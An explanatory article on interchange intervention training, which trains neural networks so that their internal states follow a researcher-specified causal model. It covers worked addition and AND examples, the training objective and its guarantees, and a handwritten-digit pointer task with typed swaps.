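# Interchange Intervention Training: Making Neural Networks Implement Known Algorithms

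## Causal models, alignments and interchange interventions

Interchange intervention training (IIT) trains a neural network so that its internal computation follows an algorithm that a researcher has written beforehand. Ordinary training adjusts a network until its outputs are correct but leaves open how it computes them. In IIT, the researcher also copies part of the network's internal state from one input into the processing of another, and trains the network to give the output that the algorithm gives under the same swap. Geiger, Wu and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the method in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2022. Their code page, *Codebase for Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), dates the first release to 1 December 2021.

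### What correct outputs leave open

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set by training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The lists between input and output are the network's internal states, and each number in them belongs to one unit, or neuron. Anyone who has the weights can print out all of these numbers. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls it something of a paradox that the arithmetic is fully open to inspection, yet no one can tell from working through it whether the network treats groups fairly or is safe to deploy.

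Outputs alone also cannot show which algorithm a network implements, because different algorithms can produce the same outputs. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares a recurrent network, whose four units feed back into one another, with a feed-forward chain, in which signals run only forwards. At a chosen delay, the two have identical input-output behaviour, so no number of input-output trials can tell them apart. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Every recurrent network has a feed-forward counterpart of this kind.

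### Causal models

Finding out which algorithm a network carries out requires a way of describing algorithms that also fits networks. The usual choice is a *causal model*, which has a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes its value from certain other variables, its *parents*. Input variables have no parents, no variable depends on the output variables, and the rest are intermediate. To *intervene* on a variable is to replace its rule with a chosen value and let everything downstream run as usual. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the general theory. A neural network is itself a causal model under the definition above, with neurons as variables and weighted sums as rules, so a researcher can make the same kind of intervention on the algorithm and on the network.

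*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with the example of adding three digits, *a* + *b* + *c*. One causal model of this task computes an intermediate variable *S* = *a* + *b* and then outputs *S* + *c*. On the input (1, 3, 5), *S* is 4 and the output is 9. An intervention that sets *S* to 9 changes the output to 9 + 5 = 14. A different causal model computes *b* + *c* first, another computes *a* + *c* first, and another adds all three digits in one step. These models all give the same output on every ordinary input and differ only under intervention.

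### One swap, with numbers

A hypothetical network, the two-step adder, does this addition with a single layer of three hidden units. Unit 1 holds *a* + *b*, unit 2 holds *a* + *b* + *c*, and unit 3 holds *c*. The output is unit 1 plus unit 3.

An *alignment* assigns internal states of a network to variables of the causal model. Here the natural alignment pairs unit 1 with *S*. Different variables must have separate sets of neurons, but an alignment can leave some neurons out, as this one does with unit 2. When researchers analyse a trained network, they treat the alignment as a hypothesis to test, whereas in IIT they fix it before training and train the network to fit it.

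An *interchange intervention* needs two inputs. The network processes the *base input*, with a state copied in from its run on the *source input*. With Stanford AI Lab's numbers, the base is (1, 3, 5) and the source is (4, 5, 6). The researcher first runs the source through the network and records the value of unit 1, which is 4 + 5 = 9. The researcher then runs the base, where unit 1 would hold 1 + 3 = 4, and overwrites that value with 9. Unit 3 still holds the base's third digit, 5, so the network outputs 9 + 5 = 14. The same swap in the causal model sets *S* to 9 and leaves *c* at 5, which also gives 14, so the network and the causal model agree on this swap.

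An interchange intervention copies a value from a second input because the network produces that state itself, and the causal model specifies what the state should mean, which wouldn't be true of an arbitrary number. In this example, the copied state should mean that *S* is 9, as it is on the source input.

No genuine input could produce the combination of states after the swap. Unit 1 holds 9, unit 2 still holds the base's total of 9, and unit 3 holds 5, but on any genuine input unit 2 equals the sum of the other two. This is how an interchange intervention differs from trying another input. Feeding in (4, 5, 5) would also produce 14, but that only shows that the network can add, while the swap shows that the value in unit 1 affects the output in the way *a* + *b* should.

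The swap also separates the competing causal models from one another:

| Intermediate variable | Value on base (1, 3, 5) | Value on source (4, 5, 6) | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| *b* + *c* | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| *a* + *c* | 6 | 10 | 13 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 9 | 15 | 15 |

A unit that has no influence on the output would leave it at 9. Some pairs of inputs are less informative. The 2021 paper illustrates the same swap with base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6). Each digit rises by 3, so swapping in any of the three pairwise sums gives 12. A single successful swap is therefore weak evidence, so researchers run many.

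### Interchange intervention accuracy

The score over many swaps is *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of matching interchange interventions on which network and causal model give the same output. For a causal model $C$, a network $N$, a variable $V$ and the internal states $\Pi(V)$ aligned with it, Geiger and colleagues define it in the 2022 paper as, in slightly simplified notation,

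$$
\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2} \sum_{x,\,x' \in X} \mathbb{1}\Big[\, C_{V \leftarrow x'}(x) = \kappa\big(N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow x'}(x)\big) \Big]
$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs, $x$ is the base and $x'$ is the source. The subscript $V \leftarrow x'$ means that $V$ takes the value it has on the source. The function $\kappa$ converts the network's raw output into the form of the causal model's answers, for instance by picking the most probable label. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. Since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs, researchers usually estimate IIA from a random sample of pairs. Behavioural accuracy is the special case in which the base and source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing.

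A causal model is an *abstraction* of a network under a given alignment when every matching intervention on the two produces the same output, which makes IIA equal to 1. One can then use the simpler causal model to predict the network's output under these interventions, without tracing the network's arithmetic.

Networks with only ordinary training seldom reach that point with an interesting causal model. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI, to add three numbers between 1 and 10 without error, and used IIA to find which intermediate sum it forms. They used an optimiser to align each candidate variable with a set of directions in a layer's state, whereas in the toy network above a single neuron was enough. Up to layer 4 the three numbers were still separate,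 and by layer 11 only the full total was left. In the layers between, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the sum of either other pair, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number while it is processing the second. Even that fit was partial. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an IIA of 70% in such a case would mean that the causal model is a mostly correct account of the network or a thoroughly misleading one, which cannot be determined from the score alone.

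The causal model that adds everything in one step had perfect IIA at every layer. This model is easy to satisfy because it requires only that the layer's state contain enough information somewhere to determine the answer. An IIA score therefore means little unless we know how much the causal model requires of the network.

A perfect score may not single out one algorithm, even for a non-trivial causal model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every subset of neurons against two candidate algorithms. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 1, each at several places in the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues had described causal abstraction as a way to determine how a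 network in fact produces its behaviour. That description is safe if it means finding an algorithm that predicts how the network responds to the swaps, but the result from Méloux and colleagues suggests it is too strong if it means finding the only one.

### Reading a variable, testing it, training it in

Researchers originally developed interchange interventions to analyse networks that were already trained. They were dissatisfied with an easier tool, the *probe*, which is a small separate model that learns to predict some quantity from a network's internal states. If a probe can recover *a* + *b* from a hidden layer, the layer contains that information, but the network may not use it.

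In the appendix to their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues construct a network that shows a probe can recover a value the output doesn't depend on. The network has the same hidden units as the two-step adder: *a* + *b* in unit 1, the full total in unit 2, and *c* in unit 3. But its output copies unit 2 and ignores the others. Both networks have a behavioural accuracy of 100%, and a probe on unit 1 recovers *a* + *b* perfectly in both. With base (1, 3, 5) and source (4, 5, 6), overwriting unit 1 with the source's value of 9 leaves this network's output at 9, where the causal model gives 14. Over all pairs of inputs made of digits from 0 to 9, the network's IIA for *a* + *b* in unit 1 is 6.7%.

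The 6.7% is the share of pairs in which *a* + *b* is the same for base and source, so the swap should not change the output. In a task with only two or three possible outputs, far more swaps leave the correct answer unchanged, so a network that ignores the aligned variable can still score a fairly high IIA. For this reason, the 2021 analysis looked separately at swaps that should change the output.

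The same contrast appears in networks trained on language. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) studies BERT, a language model from Google, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Negation reverses the answer, so "dance" entails "move", but "not move" entails "not dance". After training on a general collection of sentence pairs, BERT was right on 94.4% of the examples without "not" and on 2.2% of those with it. Further training on negated examples raised the second figure to 90%, on words that had not appeared under negation during that training. A short algorithm solves the task completely. It finds the relation between the two differing words, stores it in a variable, and reverses it if "not" is present. Probing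 results were consistent with BERT having learned this algorithm, but probes could not show that BERT used the stored relation. Interchange interventions could, and on large subsets of the examples BERT responded to them as the algorithm does.

The 2021 analysis used harder sentences, with quantifiers such as "every" and "no", and compared probes and swaps location by location. Probes found the relation between the sentences' object phrases at nearly every location examined in BERT, but swaps found only a few locations where that relation affected the output in the right way.

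When testing a network, the researcher has to guess where a variable might be, and Stanford AI Lab describes the number of possible alignments in a large model as astronomical. A failed test may mean that the network works differently from the causal model, or only that the researcher looked in the wrong place. If the network does work differently, the test offers no way to change it. With IIT, the researcher instead chooses the place, runs the swaps during training, and adjusts the weights whenever the network's output differs from the causal model's.

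The researcher has to supply the causal model for both causal analysis and IIT. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes causal analysis as testing a supplied structure and IIT as imposing one. IIT therefore cannot help someone who does not yet know at least part of an algorithm for the task.

There are three reasons to train a network to implement a known algorithm. The first is interpretability: the higher the IIA, the more a user is entitled to reason about the causal model in place of the network. The second is generalization. Knowledge of a task's structure can make up for gaps in the training data, and a network with the right structure may handle combinations of inputs that were absent from training. Geiger, Wu and colleagues had both of these goals in 2022. The third is to help people who build interpretability tools. They rarely know what algorithm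 a network contains, so they cannot easily check what their tools report. If they use a network trained to implement a known algorithm, they can compare the tools' output with that algorithm.

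## A two-input logic network: how the training objective works

In their 2022 paper, Geiger and colleagues explain the training step with a network small enough to check by hand. It computes logical AND, which is true only when both inputs are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, its two hidden units and its score are

$$
h_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2, \qquad \text{score} = h_1 + h_2 - 1
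$$

and the network answers "true" when the score is above zero. (The caption of the original figure codes false as −1, but the weights published after training only come out if false is 0.) All four answers are right:

| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (T, T) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| (T, F) | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
| (F, T) | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
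| (F, F) | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | false |

The causal model has two intermediate variables, $V_1$ and $V_2$, which hold the first and second inputs, and its output is $V_1$ AND $V_2$. The alignment pairs $V_1$ with $h_1$ and $V_2$ with $h_2$. The four possible input combinations make 16 ordered pairs of base and source, and each pair allows a swap of either variable, so there are 32 interchange interventions to check.

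### Six swaps that fail

The network's output differs from the causal model's on six of them. In each, the causal model outputs "true", and the network outputs "false" because $h_1 + h_2$ does not exceed 1.

| Variable swapped | Base | Source | $h_1 + h_2$ after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V_1$ | (T, T) | (T, F) | 0.45 + 0.55 = 1.00 |
| $V_1$ | (F, T) | (T, T) | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 |
| $V_1$ | (F, T) | (T, F) | 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95 |
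| $V_2$ | (T, T) | (F, T) | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 |
| $V_2$ | (T, F) | (T, T) | 0.45 + 0.55 = 1.00 |
| $V_2$ | (T, F) | (F, T) | 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95 |

That makes the IIA 26 out of 32, or 81.25%. This is not much better than the 75% a network would score by always answering "false", since only eight of the 32 swaps should give "true". The network gets two of those eight right, and in both, the base and source are (T, T), so the swap changes nothing.

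The failures come from the two small weights of 0.05. Unit 1 should depend only on the first input, but it also depends slightly on the second, and unit 2 depends slightly on the first. On (T, T) these weights add 0.10 to the total, raising it from 0.95 to 1.05, just over the threshold. A swap can remove one or both of these 0.05 contributions. For instance, if unit 1's value comes from (T, F), it still reflects a true first input but lacks the 0.05 that a true second input would have added.

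### One training update

Geiger and colleagues repair the network with a single update on one of the failing swaps. Unit 1 takes the value 0.45 from (T, F), and unit 2 takes the value 0.5 from (F, T). The score is 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, and the target from the causal model is "true".

The paper's new weights match, to four decimal places, one step of gradient descent on the logistic loss with a step size of 0.1, so the paper presumably used this method. Gradient descent changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. For a target of "true", the logistic loss on a score $s$ is $\ln(1 + e^{-s})$. Its slope at $s = -0.05$ is −0.5125, so raising the score lowers the loss, and each weight moves by 0.1 × 0.5125 = 0.05125 times its effect on the score.

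| Weight | Before | Effect on the score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ into $h_1$ | 0.45 | 1 | 0.5012 |
| $x_2$ into $h_1$ | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| $x_1$ into $h_2$ | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| $x_2$ into $h_2$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5512 |
| $h_1$ into the score | 1 | 0.45 | 1.0231 |
| $h_2$ into the score | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0256 |
| Constant | −1 | 1 | −0.9488 |

The two leaks stay as they were, because unit 1 was computed from an input where $x_2$ is 0, and unit 2 from an input where $x_1$ is 0. The same swap now gives

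$$
1.0231 \times 0.5012 + 1.0256 \times 0.5512 - 0.9488 \approx 0.13
$$

which is above zero, so the answer is "true". No other swap that should give "true" has a lower score than this one, and the highest score among the swaps that should give "false" is about −0.28. All 32 swaps are therefore right and IIA is 100%. The four ordinary answers are still correct too.

One ordinary update on the input (T, T), with the same loss and step size, also brings IIA to 100%, so the example doesn't show that AND needs swaps. But the ordinary update nearly doubles the leaks, from 0.05 to about 0.099, because on (T, T) a leak contributes as much to the score as any other weight. Under the swap a leak contributes nothing, so the update changes only the weights that should matter according to the causal model. In a network this small, the difference doesn't affect the answers.

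### The general objective

For any causal model $C$ with a variable $V$, and a network $N^\theta$ with weights $\theta$ and aligned states $\Pi(V)$, the IIT loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IIT}}(\theta) = \sum_{x,\,x' \in X} \mathrm{Loss}\Big( C_{V \leftarrow x'}(x),\; N^{\theta}_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow x'}(x) \Big)
$$

with $x$ as the base and $x'$ as the source, as in the definition of IIA. Where IIA counts agreements, the loss measures how far the network's raw scores are from the causal model's answer. The function $\kappa$, which turns raw scores into an answer, drops out of the formula. Picking the most probable label is a step with no useful slope, and gradient descent needs slopes.

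In practice nobody sums over all pairs. Each training step draws a few pairs at random:

```
given: causal model C, network N with weights θ, alignment Π,
       loss weights α and β

repeat until training ends:
    draw a base input x with its label y, and a source input x'
    choose an aligned variable V

    v      = value of V when C runs on x'
    target = output of C on x, with V set to v

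    z      = value of the states Π(V) when N runs on x'
    output = output of N on x, with Π(V) set to z

    swap_loss = Loss(target, output)
    task_loss = Loss(y, ordinary output of N on x)

    change θ by one gradient step that lowers
        α · task_loss + β · swap_loss
```

The network never receives the value of $V$ as a training target. The causal model uses $v$ to compute the correct output, and the network can encode $V$ in any numbers that the rest of its computation can use. Stanford AI Lab describes each swap as a new training instance, which the causal model can label even though no one collected it.

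The IIT loss in a sense already includes the task loss, since a pair whose base and source are the same input is an ordinary training example. But the two inputs are almost never the same when pairs are drawn at random from a large dataset, so a separate term ensures that the network also learns from unmodified inputs.

### Gradients through two computations

Ordinary training works backwards from the output to the input and assigns each weight its share of the error. After a swap, the output depends on two inputs. Write $z = g_\theta(x')$ for the state that the network computes on the source, $\hat y = f_\theta(x, z)$ for the output it computes on the base with that state in place, and $\ell$ for the loss on this one swap. The chain rule then gives

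$$
\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat y}\left( \frac{\partial f_\theta(x, z)}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial f_\theta(x, z)}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial g_\theta(x')}{\partial \theta} \right)
$$

The left-hand term in the bracket carries the gradient through the base run, to the weights above the swap and to the weights below it that feed the unswapped parts of the layer. The right-hand term carries the gradient through the copied state into the source run, to the weights that produced that state. The value the base run would have had at the swapped location gets no gradient, because it no longer affects anything.

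A weight below the swap can therefore receive two corrections in one training step, one for how it processed the base and one for the source. The AND network is too small to show this because its two hidden units share no weights. The run on (T, F) corrected only unit 1, and the run on (F, T) corrected only unit 2. In a deeper network, the layers below the swap process both inputs with the same weights.

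If a programmer treated the copied state as a fixed number, training would correct only the base run. The later layers could learn to use whatever was at the aligned location, but the earlier layers would not be trained to put the source's value of $V$ there. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2021) handles this by overwriting the neurons in place, which lets gradients pass through the copied value. Its method trains a small network to imitate a larger one, which takes the place of the causal model. The larger network goes through the same swaps, but without gradients, since its weights must not change.

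### What zero loss proves

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the IIT loss is zero, the causal model is an abstraction of the network, with an IIA of 1. The proof assumes that the loss function is never negative and that $\mathrm{Loss}(t, \hat y) = 0$ implies $t = \kappa(\hat y)$, which means the network's answer matches the target on any swap with zero loss.

1. Suppose $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IIT}}(\theta) = 0$. The loss is a sum of terms that are never negative, so every term is zero.
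2. By the second assumption, $C_{V \leftarrow x'}(x) = \kappa\big(N^{\theta}_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow x'}(x)\big)$ for every base $x$ and every source $x'$.
3. That equation, for all pairs, is the definition of abstraction for $V$ under the alignment $\Pi$.

The proof is short because the loss is more or less the definition of abstraction, rewritten as a quantity to minimise. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will bring the loss to zero, and its conclusion applies only to the cases included in the sum.

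The sum runs over all pairs of inputs, but real training uses only a tiny fraction of them. For one of their language tasks, Geiger and colleagues had 500,000 training examples, which make 250 billion ordered pairs. They sampled 50,000 bases with 20 sources each, or one million pairs, which is about four in every million possible pairs. A low loss on those pairs is statistical evidence about the rest, and even weaker evidence about inputs unlike the training data. *PLOT* (2026), which deals with the related problem of finding alignments in trained networks, similarly notes that a high IIA score supports an alignment on the pairs tested but does not by itself establish exact abstraction.

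The guarantee also holds only for the alignment the researcher chose. Another part of the network could carry a second copy of the same information, and the guarantee does not cover whether such a copy exists or what it does. Later researchers added another loss to keep unaligned parts from affecting the output.

In the 2022 experiments, each variable had its own loss, computed with a version of the causal model in which that variable was the only intermediate one. These losses can miss failures that occur only when several variables are swapped at once. Suppose an AND network stores the first input in unit 1 and the second in unit 2, and keeps a spare copy of each in units outside the alignment. It outputs "unit 1 AND unit 2" unless both units differ from their copies, in which case it outputs the opposite. Swapping one variable makes at most one unit differ from its copy, so every single-variable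 swap succeeds and IIA is 100%. When both variables take their values from other inputs, both units differ from their copies in a quarter of the swaps, and the output is wrong in all of those.

The network in the 2022 figure has no such additional path to the output. In that network, a joint swap produces only combinations of $h_1$ and $h_2$ that the single swaps have already produced.

In the general theory of causal abstraction, Geiger and colleagues require joint swaps, which replace several variables at once. In their example, the task is to decide whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. With three possible shapes in four positions there are 81 inputs, and the algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for each pair. Swapping a single variable involves 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source. Swapping both, each with its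 own source, involves 81³ = 531,441. Each further variable multiplies the number of combinations by 81, so checking them all is impractical for most tasks, but one could sample joint swaps during training, as one does single swaps.

### Abstraction without zero loss

The converse does not hold. After the update, the AND network is fully abstracted by its causal model, yet the loss on the training swap has only fallen from about 0.72 to 0.63. Abstraction requires only the right answer, whereas the loss keeps falling as the score becomes more confident, even after the answer is right.

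This is fortunate, because the usual losses never reach zero. The logistic loss and its version for many labels, cross-entropy, equal $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the target. That is zero only if $p$ is exactly 1, and no finite score produces that probability. Taken literally, the theorem therefore describes a limit that training approaches but never reaches.

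The same reasoning gives a version that applies to real networks. If the loss on a swap is below $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, the target has a probability above one half, so it is the network's top choice and the swap succeeds. If this holds for every pair of inputs, the causal model is an abstraction of the network. The AND network meets this condition after the update, because its largest loss on any of the 32 swaps is 0.63. An average loss below 0.693 would not be enough, because a few swaps can still fail when the average is low. To test whether abstraction holds, researchers should therefore measure IIA and not rely on the training loss.

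### What the user must choose

Before training, someone has to write the causal model, choose the alignment, decide how to sample pairs, and set the loss weights. There is no standard method for making any of these choices.

Geiger and colleagues note that their causal model for following commands in a grid world is not the only one that solves the task and may not be the best one for generalization. They also found that performance depended substantially on the alignment, which specifies the internal states that stand for each variable. In principle any internal state could stand for any variable, but some places in a network are far easier to train than others, and the only method they give for finding them is trial and error.

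The choice of pairs matters because the network learns little from a swap when base and source have the same value of $V$. For the language task with a million sampled pairs, Geiger and colleagues tried to ensure that swaps from ten of the 20 sources for each base would have an effect. In the grid-world experiments, they saw that how they formed the pairs affected performance, but left the reasons for later work.

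The loss function can also vary. The 2022 experiments use cross-entropy against the causal model's answer. *CAuSE* (2025), which trains a network to explain a classifier's decisions, compares two full probability distributions, using Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much they differ. This is possible when the "causal model" is itself a network that outputs probabilities.

Wu and colleagues gave the swap loss and three ordinary distillation losses equal weight. *InterpBench* (2024) has separate weights for the task loss, the swap loss and the added loss on unaligned parts. In tests on four randomly chosen networks, making the third weight half as large as the other two usually worked best, but some networks were much more sensitive to it than others, so users should expect to tune it.

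### Computing cost and software

An ordinary training step runs the network forwards once and backwards once. A swap needs a forward run on the source, at least as far as the aligned layer, a forward run on the base with the copied state, and a backward pass through both. With the task loss included, one step takes up to three forward runs. A causal model written as a short program adds almost no computation. If a large network supplies the targets instead, it also needs two runs per swap, making four in total, plus those for the ordinary losses.

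The early experiments were small enough for this to be practical. Training on the grid-world task took about a day on a single consumer graphics card, an RTX 2080 Ti. Wu and colleagues distilled BERT with swaps in about nine hours on four A100 data-centre cards.

Researchers can use *pyvene*, a free library by Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), instead of writing the swapping code themselves. It wraps a network written in PyTorch, the most common programming framework for such work, and attaches small functions to chosen parts of the network. These functions save internal states during one run and overwrite them during another. The library also handles recurrent networks, where the same component runs many times and the swap must happen at one particular step.

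Wu (2024), in *Introduction to pyvene*, gives a short example of IIT with GPT-2 small. The base is "The capital of Spain is", the source is "The capital of Italy is", and the swap copies the state at the country's name after one of the middle layers. One command turns on gradients for the network's 124 million weights, and a backward pass then computes them. The user still has to supply the causal model, the targets and the loss. *pyvene* can also copy states from several sources into one base, which allows training on joint swaps. Wu (2024) acknowledges that supporting such complex schemes reduces computational efficiency, and lists training across many processors as future work.

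### Two other ways to use the same causal model

If IIT improves a network, the improvement might come from the knowledge in the causal model rather than from the swaps. Geiger and colleagues therefore compared IIT with two methods that use the same causal model but don't swap internal states.

*Multi-task training* adds a second job: predicting the causal model's variables. A small linear classifier reads the aligned state and tries to name the value of $V$, and the network's weights change along with the classifier's so that the prediction improves. For a classifier $P_V$ and cross-entropy loss CE, the added loss is

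$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{multi}} = \sum_{x \in X} \mathrm{CE}\big( V(x),\; P_V(\Pi(V)(x)) \big)
$$

where $V(x)$ is the variable's value on input $x$ and $\Pi(V)(x)$ is the network's aligned state on that input. This is a probe that is allowed to change the network it reads, and it costs little, since it needs no second run. It also shares the weakness of probes, since the loss rewards the network for storing $V$ whether or not the output depends on it. The earlier addition network that ignores its stored $a + b$ would do well on this loss.

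*Data augmentation* creates additional training inputs by replacing part of one input with the corresponding part of another, and uses the causal model to label the results. The network then trains on these new examples as usual. This can fill gaps in the training data, but every example is a genuine input, so it constrains only the network's outputs. In the AND network, replacing the first value of the base (F, T) with the "true" from (T, F) gives (T, T). The network already gives the correct output for (T, T), even though the corresponding swap inside the network fails. Data augmentation also requires the variable to correspond to a part of the input that can be replaced, such as a phrase in a sentence.

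Either method can be used with IIT. The classifier loss can be added to the swap loss in the same training step, and Geiger and colleagues tested that combination in all three case studies.

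## Handwritten digits with a pointer: typed variables and generalization

The first of the three case studies is a visual task in which one handwritten digit determines which of three others is the answer. Zhang, Raghu and colleagues (2021) designed it in *Pointer Value Retrieval* to test indirection, the ability to use one part of an input as an instruction about where to look in the rest. Each input is a two-by-two grid of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The top-left digit is the pointer. If it is 5, for example, the answer is the bottom-left digit.

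To find out whether a network had learned this rule, Zhang and colleagues kept certain digits out of certain positions during training:

| Position | Pointer digits that select it | Digits withheld there in training |
|---|---|---|
| Top right | 0–3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Bottom left | 4–6 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Bottom right | 7–9 | 7, 8, 9, 0 |

In the test images, these three positions hold only the withheld digits. Of the 10,000 possible combinations of four digits, 2,940 can occur in training and 360 in the test, with no overlap. The pointer position can hold any digit, so every digit appears somewhere in training. A network that recognized digits the same way in every position and followed the pointer would pass the test.

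Zhang and colleagues trained two standard image networks, VGG and ResNet. Both reached 100% accuracy on the training images, and also on new images when no digits were withheld, but on the withheld digits they scored below the 10% expected from random guessing. In training, the answer is never 1, 2 or 3 when the pointer selects the top right. The networks learned this regularity, so they gave those three answers very low scores in the cases where one of them was correct. Zhang and colleagues asked whether a new training objective could prevent such errors, and a year later Geiger and colleagues tried IIT on the same split.

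### The causal model and the four quadrants

The causal model has a variable for each of the four images, a variable for the digit in each image, and an output $O$. With TL, TR, BL and BR for the four positions, the rule for the output is

$$
O = \begin{cases} Y_{\mathrm{TR}} & \text{if } Y_{\mathrm{TL}} \in \{0,1,2,3\} \\ Y_{\mathrm{BL}} & \text{if } Y_{\mathrm{TL}} \in \{4,5,6\} \\ Y_{\mathrm{BR}} & \text{if } Y_{\mathrm{TL}} \in \{7,8,9\} \end{cases}
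$$

The causal model looks up each digit $Y$ in the MNIST labels instead of recognizing the handwriting. It therefore needs the labels of all four images, whereas ordinary training uses only the final answer.

The network is ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network. It slides small filters over the image, so each value in its early layers depends only on a small patch. Geiger and colleagues took the layer after the first max-pooling step, which keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Only one layer of filters comes before this step. They divided the max-pooled layer into four quadrants, $Q_{\mathrm{TL}}$, $Q_{\mathrm{TR}}$, $Q_{\mathrm{BL}}$ and $Q_{\mathrm{BR}}$, and aligned each with the digit variable for the same position. For images of 80 by 80 pixels, the size Zhang and colleagues used, each quadrant contains 6,400 numbers.

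The alignment worked only when each quadrant lay directly above its own image, which Geiger and colleagues attribute to the way convolutions keep information in place. Aligning layers closer to the output was ineffective, and the dimensions of ResNet18 suggest why. In the aligned layer, each value depends on a patch 11 pixels wide, so the quadrants share almost no information. Four layers of filters later, the patch is 43 pixels wide, which is more than the 40 pixels allotted to each digit, so a quadrant there can mix information from several digits. This failure does not prove that no such solution exists in a later layer.

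A clear advantage of the early layer is that it has no unaligned part that could hold a second copy of a digit. The four quadrants make up the whole layer, and all of the network's information about the image passes through it.

It also limits what a high IIA can show. $Y_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is supposed to be a recognized digit, but one layer of filters can detect little more than edges and strokes. The swaps can't distinguish strokes from a recognized digit, because copying the strokes of a 3 has the same effect on the answer as copying the number 3. A high IIA therefore shows that the later layers treat each quadrant as holding one digit, but not that the network has recognized the digit by that point.

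### Typed interventions

In an ordinary interchange intervention, a value goes back into the variable it came from. The source's top-right digit can only replace the base's top-right digit. But the four digit variables have the same range of values, 0 to 9, and the four quadrants have the same shape, so Geiger and colleagues also copied values from one position to another. They call variables that are interchangeable in this way variables of the same type. For a model $M$, a base $x$, a source $x'$ and two variables $V$ and $V'$ of the same type, the output of a typed intervention is

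$$
M_{V' \leftarrow V(x')}(x)
$$

Here $V(x')$ is the value of $V$ on the source, and it replaces the value of $V'$ in the run on the base. The training loss adds up the cross-entropy over all pairs of inputs and all pairs of positions $w$ and $w'$:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{typed}}(\theta) = \sum_{x,\,x'} \; \sum_{w,\,w'} \mathrm{CE}\Big( C_{Y_{w'} \leftarrow Y_w(x')}(x),\; N^{\theta}_{Q_{w'} \leftarrow Q_w(x')}(x) \Big)
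$$

There are 16 pairs of positions. In four of them $w$ and $w'$ are the same, which gives the ordinary swaps.

Take two images that could both occur in training, and compare two ways of replacing the base's top-right digit:

| | Pointer (top left) | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Source | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Ordinary swap, top right to top right | 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
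| Typed swap, bottom left to top right | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The typed swap replaces the base's $Q_{\mathrm{TR}}$ with the source's $Q_{\mathrm{BL}}$. The pointer is still 2, so the causal model now outputs 3, and training adjusts the network towards that output.

No training image has a 3 in the top right. The ordinary swap can't put one there either, because its source is also a training image. The typed swap can, because it can take a 3 from the bottom left, where 3 is allowed. Typed swaps thus train the network's later layers on the pairs of digit and position that are missing from the images.

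### Results

Geiger and colleagues trained ResNet18 in six ways and report these percentages:

| Training | Behavioural accuracy, training | Behavioural accuracy, test | IIA, training | IIA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.10 | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| Multi-task | 99.64 | 0.00 | 89.35 | 20.50 |
| IIT without typing | 99.41 | 0.09 | 99.47 | 16.88 |
| Data augmentation | 99.40 | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |
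| IIT | 99.60 | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |
| IIT plus multi-task | 99.60 | 96.01 | 99.10 | 96.64 |

"IIT" here includes typed swaps. All six networks are nearly perfect on the training images, but three of them fail almost completely on the test images.

IIT without typing has the highest IIA on the training data, at 99.47%, but gets almost every test image wrong. The zero-loss guarantee covers only the inputs used in the loss, which don't include the test images.

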